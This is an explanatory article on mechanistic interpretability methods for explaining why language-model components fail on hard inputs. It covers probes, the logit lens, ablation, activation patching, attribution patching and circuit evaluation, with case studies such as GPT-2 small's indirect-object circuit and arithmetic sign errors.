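# Mechanistic Explanations of Why Neural Network Components Fail on Hard Inputs

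## Components, hard inputs, and the difference between where and why

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. When a network makes a mistake, researchers can often find the part that made the wrong answer more likely, but explaining why that part does so on some inputs and not others is a separate and harder problem.

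*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) uses 147 + 255 = 402 as an example of a sum that small language models get wrong. They output 3 as the first digit, so a model that gets the other two digits right answers 302. Saying that the models are bad at arithmetic doesn't explain the error, because they add most pairs of three-digit numbers correctly. Naming the layer at which the 3 overtakes the 4 is more informative, but it doesn't help predict which other sums will fail. The paper proposes an explanation that does: the model picks the first digit after looking ahead only as far as the tens column. Here the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units column, which the model doesn't use when picking the first digit.

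### From tokens to logits

Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B split 147 into three tokens, one per digit, while Llama-3-8B keeps it as one token. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it and adds its output, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

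A layer adds to the stream twice, first through attention and then through a second block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update of the residual stream x as:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, moving information from one token position to another. Each head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention weight its position gets, and the weights add up to one. The head then sums the values using these weights and writes the result into the current position's residual stream. Separate parameters determine where a head reads and what it copies, so a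 head can fail by reading from the wrong token or by copying the wrong information from the right one.

An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position independently. It contains thousands of neurons, each with two sets of weights. The first set determines how strongly the neuron responds to the incoming vector, and the second is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by that response. Heads, MLP layers and neurons are all components, meaning parts of the network whose output a researcher can measure and replace separately.

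After the last layer, the output matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. For 147 + 255 the contest is between "4" and "3", and the useful number is the gap between them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, define this margin for an input x with correct answer y as:

margin(x) = logit(y) − the highest logit among the other candidates

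A negative margin means an error. With invented figures, if the correct answer "4" scores 11.2 and "3" scores 11.9, the margin is −0.7. The margin depends on which rival answers the researcher allows, and one of the tasks has only two candidates. Because the final vector is a sum, the margin can be split, up to the rescaling, into a contribution from each component. A head that adds 0.5 to "4" and 2 to "3" lowers the margin by 1.5, whatever the other components do.

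### What a probe and a logit lens can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some quantity out of a model's internal vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio's 2017 work as an early influential example. For the opening sum, a probe can test whether the units digit of the answer is already readable when the model picks the first digit. A good score can show that the information is present in a linearly readable form, but the probe may instead have memorised which words go with which labels. Researchers check for this by running control tasks with random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. A bad score does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

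Even a sound probe does not establish whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this in tiny transformers with two layers of one head each, trained to close nested brackets with the right type. A probe could decode nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth. Yet removing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy on the harder test sets at all. Blocking the single attention link from the closing position back to the matching opener cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one. However, further interventions indicated that the probed directions help determine where attention goes, so the depth signal cannot be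 called unused.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, some middle-layer vectors influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the vectors at the object positions, but changing those vectors had no effect on the answer.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the output matrix, which normally runs only after the last layer, to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This shows which token would rank first if processing stopped there. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens shows information present at that layer, which may not be what the model uses or what it will answer. For example, a token that ranks first at layer 10 may not rank first after the last layer.

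The logit lens is also unreliable in the middle layers of a network, because vectors there are encoded differently from the ones the output matrix is suited to. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) compares it with the tuned lens, which first applies a trained correction at each layer. For one completion, "worst" after "the best of times", the logit lens showed the computation only from layer 9, while the tuned lens showed it from layer 3. The middle layers may therefore be computing something even when the logit lens shows nothing there.

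### Three claims about one error

A hard input is one of a kind that a model gets wrong even though it succeeds on easier inputs of the same task. This definition excludes tasks the model cannot do at all, because they have no working mechanism that could fail, and isolated errors that have nothing in common. Which inputs are hard depends on the model. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) collected cases in which a model works through a long calculation and gets one plus or minus sign wrong. For determinants of 4×4 matrices, they needed 4,050 problems to collect enough of these errors from Gemma-3-27B, but only 675 for Qwen-2.5-72B.

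Someone who studies an error like this can make three claims of rising strength:

- The error occurs here. At this layer or position the wrong answer takes the lead.
- This component causes it. Changing the component's output changes the answer.
- This component does it because of what it reads and computes. On inputs of this kind it picks up a particular signal, or misses one, and its ordinary operation then favours the wrong token.

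The sign errors show that locating a failure can leave its cause unexplained. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B got every product and sum right but gave 323 for a determinant of 83 because it wrote a single minus where a plus belonged. Agarwal and colleagues replayed 3,253 right and wrong solutions from five open models, of 14 to 72 billion parameters, on determinants and integration by parts. Under the logit lens, the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70–100% of the clear-cut errors, depending on model and task. They conclude from the weak signal in the middle layers that no earlier error is carried forward, but the logit lens is known to miss information in those layers, so this evidence is weak. Correct signs also mostly appeared just as late, so location alone does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

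The late layers behaved differently in the two models. In Qwen, MLP layers 75 and 78 pushed towards minus regardless of what the model was writing, which Agarwal and colleagues call a stamp. Layer 77 opposed this push, and on their account errors came when the push went unopposed. In Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 was an amplifier, strengthening whichever sign was already ahead. Saying that "late MLP layers write the wrong sign" describes both models but hides this difference. The stamp begins to explain why Qwen fails, since it should cause errors where plus is correct. The amplifier leaves unexplained why the wrong sign was ahead in Llama. The stamp also can't explain 104 of Qwen's 206 determinant errors, in which the model wrote plus where minus was correct.

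The second claim can fail where the first holds. The researchers subtracted a "minus" direction from the residual stream at the layers they had identified, and counted how many wrongly written minus signs flipped to plus. With the strongest subtraction, 21 of 26 flipped in Llama's integration problems and 11 of 39 in Qwen's determinants. Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped 1 case in 923 across all the models. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model whose errors were the most sharply localized, only 6 of 173 flipped on determinants and 4 of 108 on integration. About 15 of Phi-4's layers write the sign, and on determinant errors the wrong sign led the correct one by a median of 17.8 logits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that subtraction works well on stamps and poorly on amplifiers. Their figures fit this poorly, since Llama, the clearest amplifier, flipped more readily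 than Qwen, the clearest stamp. The number of layers involved and the size of the lead seem to be better explanations.

### Five tests of an explanation

People want the third kind of claim mainly because it applies beyond the errors already collected. If the lookahead account of addition is right, a user can tell which untried sums to distrust, and an engineer knows what to change. This kind of claim also exposes accounts that seem complete because they explain how a model succeeds, but don't explain how it fails. Zhang and colleagues examined published and automatically extracted circuits, which are subsets of components that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, with all other components set to average values, the circuits matched nearly all of the model's right answers but fewer than half of its wrong ones.

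Five tests separate a reason from a location:

1. The explanation predicts which inputs fail. For addition it has to single out sums whose tens digits make 9, and those sums have to fail more often than others of the same length. The prediction counts for more when researchers fix it beforehand. Agarwal and colleagues registered 29 predictions before scoring their held-out data, and 23 came true.

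2. It reproduces the particular wrong answer. A missed carry gives 302 and does not give 412. Zhang and colleagues call this test necessary but not sufficient, and their own results show why. Where there were only two possible answers, simply tilting all the scores towards the usual wrong one recovered at least as many errors as more elaborate attempts did.

3. Interventions work in both directions. Putting the suspect signal into a run that went well should spoil it, and putting the healthy signal into a failed run should repair it. The sign errors passed half of this. In Mistral-Small-24B, inserting a signal averaged over wrong runs broke 79 of 107 correct answers, while the opposite transfer repaired almost nothing in any model. Those layers can carry a wrong sign, but whatever distinguishes a failed run from a good one seems to lie elsewhere.

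4. The evidence excludes rival explanations. One rival is dull and common: the component may matter for producing any fluent text at all, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, and so register in every experiment. Another is that a different set of components would have done as well. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, and the researchers found no reliable sign that they computed different things.

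5. A repair that follows from the explanation works on new inputs and does little harm elsewhere. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, count both sides. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it navigated websites and named page elements that did not exist. Their best intervention strengthened the attention heads of layer 22 and halved three MLP layers. It fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. A variant that also strengthened the heads of layer 27 fixed 5.9% and spoiled 21.7%.

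The harm can be much worse than that. Subtracting the direction corrected Llama's wrong minus signs, but it also overturned 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants, and none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction represented "minus", whether or not the sign was correct. A failed repair does not by itself refute an explanation, though. In Phi-4, so many layers write the sign that even a correct explanation of a few of them would give an engineer little means of correcting it.

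### Which models the evidence covers

Most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, as *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes, and most come from open-weight models with up to some tens of billions of parameters. Researchers need the weights to measure and replace components, and tracing causes in fine detail requires prohibitive resources beyond 100 billion parameters, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. Agarwal and colleagues used one model with 675 billion parameters, but only to locate 51 errors, and they ran no interventions on it.

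The best models of late 2026 get most simple tasks right, but not every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark from November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family is based on a seed question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the set leans towards known weaknesses. The top five models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between best-case and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

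The methods above are hard to apply to failures of that sort. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, while most mechanistic work on errors deals with text. The errors are also intermittent, whereas Agarwal and colleagues and Baeumel and colleagues both ran their models with sampling randomness at or near zero, so a given prompt fails the same way each time. A finding about carries in Gemma-7B may not hold for other models, and nobody can tell from a frontier model's answers alone whether its occasional errors have the same cause.

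## How ablation, activation patching and error attribution test an explanation

Suppose three attention heads determine the margin on a hard input. Head A adds 2, head B subtracts 3 and head C adds 0.5, so the margin is −0.5 and the model answers incorrectly. On an easy input of the same task, heads A and C contribute the same amounts but head B subtracts only 1, so the margin is +1.5 and the model answers correctly.

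Removing head B from the hard run repairs the error, raising the margin to +2.5. Doubling head A's output also repairs it, raising the margin to +1.5, even though head A's output was the same on both inputs. So a successful repair doesn't show what went wrong. Comparing the two runs is more informative because it shows that only head B changed, but it doesn't explain why head B wrote −3 on the hard input and −1 on the other.

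### Reading and removing contributions

Figures like +2 and −3 come from direct logit attribution, which multiplies one component's output by the output matrix to find how much it adds to each answer's logit. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer to measure these effects by the difference between two logits, because contributions to it roughly add up. Contributions to a probability add up less well, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

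Direct logit attribution counts only what a component writes straight into the answer, so it misses an earlier head that supplies head B with bad information. The margin can also be misleading on hard inputs. The wrong answer has the top score there, so an intervention that simply damages the model tends to lower that score and improve the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

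Ablation changes the run itself, commonly in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input. For head B, zero ablation gives a margin of +2.5. If its average contribution were −1.5, mean ablation would give +1, and resampling from the easy input gives +1.5. All three repair the error here, but they can disagree in other cases. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the usual objection that zero and mean ablation put the network into states no real input produces. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the choice of ablation method can also change which circuit a search recovers for the same model and task.

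Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the three methods on one scale. Take a neuron whose activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one (the figures are invented). The midpoint, 3, favours neither. The dose of any replacement value is:

dose = (replacement − midpoint) / (original − midpoint)

The original value has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0 and the false statement's value −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3, so zero ablation inserts a "false" signal three times as strong as a real false statement would produce, rather than removing the signal. The dose also varies from prompt to prompt, and the experimenter doesn't choose it.

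### Swapping activations between paired runs

Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another:

1. Run the model on one input and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on a second input, overwriting the chosen activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the margin moves, and repeat for every component of interest.

Copying an activation from a correct run into a failing one, called denoising, shows whether that activation is enough to restore the right answer. Copying the other way, called noising, shows whether the correct run depended on it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. Restoring one component won't fix a run that fails because two components are both wrong, and corrupting one won't break a run that succeeds because either of two components would do. A related technique, back-patching,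 copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one.

Activation patching can only reveal components that handle the difference between the two inputs. Swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people. It doesn't find components that detect that the answer should be a country, because both prompts require one. Researchers therefore pick inputs that differ in one respect. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", exchanging the first two names changes their positions but not the answer, Mary. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" instead makes the answer John, with the same opening.

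An older method made the second input by adding random noise to the vectors of the important words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared this with replacing words so that both inputs are ordinary prompts. With 145 matched pairs of factual prompts, the researchers could patch in both directions and had a natural wrong answer to measure against. Adding noise has neither advantage, and Heimersheim and Nanda add that the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly too weak.

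Studying errors also requires that the model get one input of the pair right and the other wrong. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) built such pairs in *When Context Changes* to study a failure in which models return an outdated value after an update. Given "city = Rome" and later "city = Oslo", a model asked for the current city may answer Rome. The researchers renamed the variable in the earlier assignments, so that "city = Rome" might become "farm = Rome". This removed only the competition for the name "city" and left the values, their positions, the last assignment and the question unchanged. They used 120 such pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, chosen from 301 candidates. By construction, these pairs cover only failures that renaming fixes.

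### Finding out why a head wrote what it wrote

In the three-head example, copying head B's output from the easy run into the hard run lifts the margin from −0.5 to +1.5. The whole difference between the runs passes through head B. The next step is to patch its inputs separately, leaving everything else as it was in the hard run:

- Queries from the easy run change what the head looks for. If they restore −1, something has gone wrong at the current position before head B runs.
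- Keys from the easy run change how well earlier tokens match. If they restore −1, head B was reading from the wrong token because that token's key matched too well, or the right token's key too poorly.
- Values from the easy run leave attention where it was and change what the head copies. If they restore −1, the head was reading from the same places but picking up different content.

Suppose patching in the keys from the easy input moves head B from −3 to −1.2, while patching in the queries and values barely changes it. Patching the keys one token at a time then shows which token is responsible, and the next step is to examine the components that wrote that token's key.

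These patches need care in models where several heads share one set of keys, because overwriting the stored keys affects every head that uses them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied a model where four heads share a set, so it recomputed the attention scores of one head instead. It ranked all 1,152 heads on one set of input pairs, used a second set to choose how many to patch, and ran the final test once on a third. The separate sets matter because a search through so many heads is bound to find some that look important by chance.

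Path patching then shows which earlier component is responsible for a bad key or query. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied name completion in GPT-2 small, describes the method as four runs. The first two record activations on the original input and on a changed one. The third repeats the original input with one sending head set to its changed value and every other head held at its original value. It records the result at the receiver, which can be a head's queries, keys or values, or the final vector. The fourth runs the original input again, replacing only the receiver's value with the recorded one. Since the other heads stay fixed in the third run, they can't pass on the change, so the result measures the link between sender and receiver.

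Guo and colleagues followed this sequence on real errors. They defined recovery as the share of the gap between the failed and successful runs that a patch closes, measured by the current value's score minus the old value's. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the keys of the outdated assignments closed 49.2% of the gap, and replacing the final query closed 11.2%. Replacing the key of the current assignment widened the gap by 21.3%.

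In the much smaller Pythia-160M, one head in layer 8 gave the current assignment an attention score 1.86 higher than the highest-scoring outdated assignment when the model answered correctly, and 6.31 lower when the model gave an old value. What the head would copy from the current assignment hardly changed: its preference for the right token was 0.20 in correct runs and 0.18 in failed ones. In failed runs, the head could still copy the right value but was attending elsewhere. Patching the inputs from twelve earlier components to this head's key closed 75% of the gap in the answer, compared with 6% for random components from the same layers.

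This comes much closer to explaining the failure than "head B wrote −3" does, but it doesn't establish that the twelve components track which assignment came last. Copying in the update's key from a successful run corrected 93% of failures when the question immediately followed the update, but only 9% when the question came after the rest of the conversation, which mentioned the old value again.

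### Estimating patches from a gradient

Patching every component one by one takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of the margin, meaning how fast it changes as each activation changes:

effect ≈ (patched activation − original activation) · gradient of the metric

The gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect treats the rest of the network as linear. Suppose the margin depends on one activation a as a − 0.2a², and the patch moves a from 0 to 3. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimated effect is 3, but the true effect is 3 − 1.8 = 1.2.

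Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the later layers respond to the patch. Their correction adds the second-order term, where δ is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives:

effect ≈ gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

In the toy case H is −0.4, so the correction is ½ × (−0.4) × 9 = −1.8, which makes the estimate exact. In GPT-2 small, a layer 4 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true patching but 27th by the gradient estimate. The correction moved it up to 12th.

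The gains from correction vary widely. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five most important components as a share of the range of true effects. For comparing numbers in Gemma-2-2B, a single correction cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. For name completion in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the patch moved the activation too far for a one-step correction. Splitting the patch into five steps lowered the error to 18%. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%. Gradient scores are therefore reasonable for choosing which components to patch, but on some tasks they are poor evidence of how much a component matters. Attribution graphs, which map how interpretable features influence one another, also rely on linear estimates.

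### Backup components and interactions

Exact patching can also understate a component's effect, because when researchers remove one component, others often compensate in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this compensation restores about 70% of the lost effect. If that happened in the three-head example, removing head B would raise the margin by 0.9 rather than 3, to +0.4. If the initial deficit were larger than 0.9, the error would remain, and head B would appear not to have caused it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation for many later-layer heads across several model families, on ordinary text as well as artificial tasks.

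Compensation takes more than one form. In GPT-2 small, some heads suppress the name the model is about to predict, and they suppress it less once the heads that copy the name are ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation on the name task to two of these suppressing heads. Other heads contribute little until the copying heads are ablated, then begin to support the correct name.

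Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation needs no special response to damage. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect. As they varied the signal in those neurons, the contributions of 68 out of 81 later units changed roughly linearly. Of those 68, 52 already opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less as it weakened. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the same pattern. This is good evidence against a special damage response in those units, but it comes mainly from one-word verdicts, and three of the ten heads didn't fit.

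A broader problem is that the effect of a patch depends on what the rest of the network is doing. In the three-head example contributions simply add up, so restoring head B in the hard run gains 2 and spoiling it in the easy run loses 2. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that real networks add an interaction term:

loss from spoiling a good run = gain from restoring a bad run + interaction

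Restoring one name-copying head in GPT-2 small improved performance by 2.575, but spoiling it reduced performance by only 0.294, an interaction of −2.281. The head ranked first among the model's 144 heads by the effect of restoring and twelfth by the effect of spoiling. By contrast, restoring only the heads that detect a repeated name did almost nothing, because the heads that use their information lacked the other inputs they needed, but spoiling them in a good run reduced performance.

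Adding up the effects of individual components can be misleading because components interact. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 lost by ablating only the 26 heads of the published circuit. With the circuit ablated, the remaining heads pushed the output towards the wrong name. Evaluations of a circuit usually ablate everything outside it, so they include such interactions. Newer evaluations also compare the circuit's errors and margins with the full model's.

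The two directions of patching agree more when the inputs are closely matched. In GPT-2 small, they ranked heads almost identically when the inputs differed in one singular or plural word (a rank correlation of 0.996), but the correlation fell to 0.509 when the second input used three unrelated names. However, closely matched pairs can miss relevant heads. Swapping the two names would drop all four heads that help to detect repetition from the top 26, because the name repeats in both versions. When explaining an error, patching in both directions over more than one kind of pair is safer than relying on a single ranking.

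### Patching a direction can open an unused route

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction within a component's output, hoping to isolate a single piece of information. In 2023 a simple construction showed how this can mislead. Take three hidden units. Unit 1 holds the input x and passes it to the output. Unit 2 also holds x, but nothing reads it. Unit 3 is always 0, but the output would count it double if it were not:

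output = unit 1 + 2 × unit 3

For x = −1, the units are (−1, −1, 0). Patching the direction that mixes units 2 and 3 equally, using its value from a run where x = 1, changes the units to (−1, 0, 1) and flips the output from −1 to +1. Patching unit 1 would have the same effect on the output, but this patch leaves unit 1 unchanged. Instead, it uses the variation in unit 2 to activate unit 3, which is dormant on every real input.

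GPT-2 small showed a similar result on the name task. Swapping the whole output of the layer 8 MLP between prompts with opposite name orders improved the margin by about 0.4, but swapping one trained direction inside it lowered the margin by about 1.3. The researchers also trained an effective direction in an MLP with random weights. Ahmad and colleagues note that others contest this interpretation. Either way, a direction that repairs errors is weak evidence about their cause unless the component also uses it in normal runs.

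### A complete repair of "9.8 or 9.11"

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) traces a number-comparison error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the attention output of layer 10. The model wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when the prompt had a question-and-answer format, but answered correctly when the format was simpler. Copying whole layers from the correct run into the incorrect one produced gibberish. Copying only layer 10's attention output corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, while doing the same for layer 9 or 11 had no effect. Copying layer 10's attention output from the incorrect run into the correct one produced the error every time. According to Sandoval, any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads were enough to correct the answer, seven were not, and the odd-numbered heads never helped.

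For this one question, the transfers in both directions are good evidence that layer 10's attention output can decide the answer. The 1,000 trials add little, because they repeat the same prompt with no sampling randomness. The test on other numbers is more informative. Only two of the five pairs failed in the question-and-answer format, and the repair worked on 9.8 and 9.11 but not on 10.9 and 10.11. The account doesn't explain why the model got 8.7 and 8.12 right in the same format, so it doesn't predict which comparisons are hard.

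The two prompt formats also differ in length, and the procedure copies activations by position over the part where the prompts overlap. The same position may therefore hold different words, and the repair may depend partly on that mismatch. To find where the runs diverge, Sandoval uses the logit lens to measure the probability of "9", but both answers begin with "9", so this probability doesn't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The margin between "8" and "11" after "9." would distinguish them.

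The claim about even-numbered heads is weaker still. In one chart, each even head has a 100% success rate on its own, but in a table, a single head has 0%. Head numbers are also largely arbitrary. In this model, groups of four neighbouring heads share keys and values, and swapping two heads within a group, along with their weights, would not change the model's answers. A strict split between odd and even heads would therefore be surprising, and the finding needs replication in other models and on more questions.

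Sandoval's proposed reason is that eight even heads together activate at least five features needed to compare numbers, while seven guarantee only four. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a vector into more interpretable parts. Their labels are based on when they are active, and Sandoval acknowledges that no experiment tested what they cause. Even if the labels are right, the account doesn't explain how the words of the prompt change what these heads read. To find out, one would patch the heads' queries, keys and values separately, with the number tokens aligned. The study locates a point where one wrong answer can be reversed but leaves the comparison error mostly unexplained.

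## Naming the wrong person in a sentence

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because the missing word names the indirect object, the person receiving the drink. The other name appears twice and belongs to the subject, the person giving the drink. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, scored the right name above the subject's name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. The average margin was 3.56.

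The rare errors cluster around particular names. The 2024 forum post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tested the model on about 9 million combinations of names, places and objects. The model preferred the subject's name in 1.348% of them, or about 125,000. Margins were especially low when Lisa was the subject. When Lisa was giving something to Katie, the average margin was 0.02, compared with 1.82 for Lisa's other recipients. The larger GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large failed on 0.044% and 0.064% of the combinations, with no obvious pattern.

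### The 26-head circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* proposes that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that is left. In the proposed circuit, 26 attention heads do this work:

- Three duplicate-token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has appeared before, and where.
- Two previous-token heads and four induction heads produce the same signal by a longer route. The previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". The induction heads then attend from the second "John" to "went" and pick it up there.
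- Four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) work at the end of the prompt. They read the signal at the second "John" and write it into the name movers' queries, which steers the name movers away from "John".
- Three name movers, also at the end of the prompt, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output.
- Two negative name movers attend to names in a similar way but lower their logits.
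- Eight backup name movers do more of the copying when researchers ablate the three name movers.

Ablating all three name movers lowered the margin by only 5%. Other heads compensated, but "backup" may be a misleading word for them, since most of those that Ahmad and colleagues could test were already opposing the signal before any ablation.

The circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin when every other head was set to its average output, but two further checks were less favourable. In the first, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should have affected both equally if the circuit left nothing out. For some sets of heads, the two margins differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original margin. Variengien, one of the paper's five authors, also ran a stricter test that kept only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit,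 and 22% of the margin remained. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small descriptions available, but that many more paths matter and have no short description.

The researchers did predict one kind of hard input from the circuit. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They wrote prompts with an extra sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives her something. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability on 23.4% of these, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit, and that they didn't fully understand how the model processes them.

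The circuit makes almost none of these errors when it runs alone. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested it on similar prompts that repeat both names, which should leave the proposed algorithm with no name to output. The full model still ranked the right name higher about 89% of the time, and the isolated circuit did so almost every time. The circuit's margin in favor of the right name was 1.285 times the model's when the recipient's name appeared twice, and 2.586 times when it appeared three times.

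The isolated circuit did better than the model because the ablation removed the information that causes the model's error. It left the second "John" as the only input to the duplicate-token heads, so they never flagged the second "Mary". The paper calls this S2 hacking, where S2 means the subject's second mention. Restoring 10 or 20 of the missing connections brought the circuit's behaviour closer to the model's.

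### Circuits that give the right answer when the model doesn't

Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce the errors GPT-2 small makes on ordinary prompts. They measured two kinds of agreement:

correct agreement = share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives

error agreement = share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives

A circuit's match with the model on errors should be measured separately from its match on all prompts, because errors are rare. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would match the model on 99.1% of all prompts without reproducing any of its errors.

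Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit and circuits found by three automated methods. ACDC deletes connections between components when deleting them barely changes the output. EAP-IG ranks connections by a gradient estimate, and Edge Pruning learns which ones to keep. The results below use mean ablation. Faithfulness is the circuit's average margin, rescaled so that 0 is the margin with everything ablated and 1 is the full model's margin.

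| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published (manual) | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Only two names compete, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right name. The manual circuit was right on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong. The automated methods' objectives did not reward correcting the model, because each method was meant to match the model's full output distribution, including its errors. Using resample ablation instead raised the manual circuit's agreement with the model to 40.6% on prompts the model got wrong, but lowered it to 91.2% on prompts the model got right.

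The circuits might miss the model's errors only because these are close calls, where any small difference between circuit and model can change the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues looked for a right answer to pair with each error, chosen by the model with a similar margin, to within 0.1 logits. They found one for 805 of the 884 errors. On these pairs, the manual circuit matched 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the errors. It gave the right name about 95% of the time when the model was narrowly right and 85% of the time when the model was narrowly wrong, so it captures little of whatever separates the two groups. The gap was smaller for EAP-IG, which matched 81.9% of the right answers and 42.4% of the errors.

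Results on other tasks were more mixed. In one task, a four-layer model with no MLP layers has to choose the next argument in a Python function's documentation from 14 candidates. It gets about a third of the prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, an eight-head manual circuit matched 77.1% of the model's right answers and 35.8% of its errors. Under resample ablation, this gap almost closed, mainly because agreement on right answers fell to 47.2%. The EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers, so circuits don't inevitably match errors less often than right answers.

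Zhang and colleagues also tested multiple-choice science questions on three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Margin matching removed some of the gaps. For Llama-3.1-8B on the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, which is lower than the 54.9% of errors it matched. On the easier questions, circuits for Gemma-2-2B still had gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points after margin matching. Researchers therefore need to compare margins before concluding that a circuit is missing a cause of error.

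The rarity of errors during circuit extraction doesn't fully explain the gaps either. Gemma-2-2B wrongly answered 38.4% of the harder science questions used to extract its circuit. With 1% of the connections, that circuit still matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but 54.4% of its errors.

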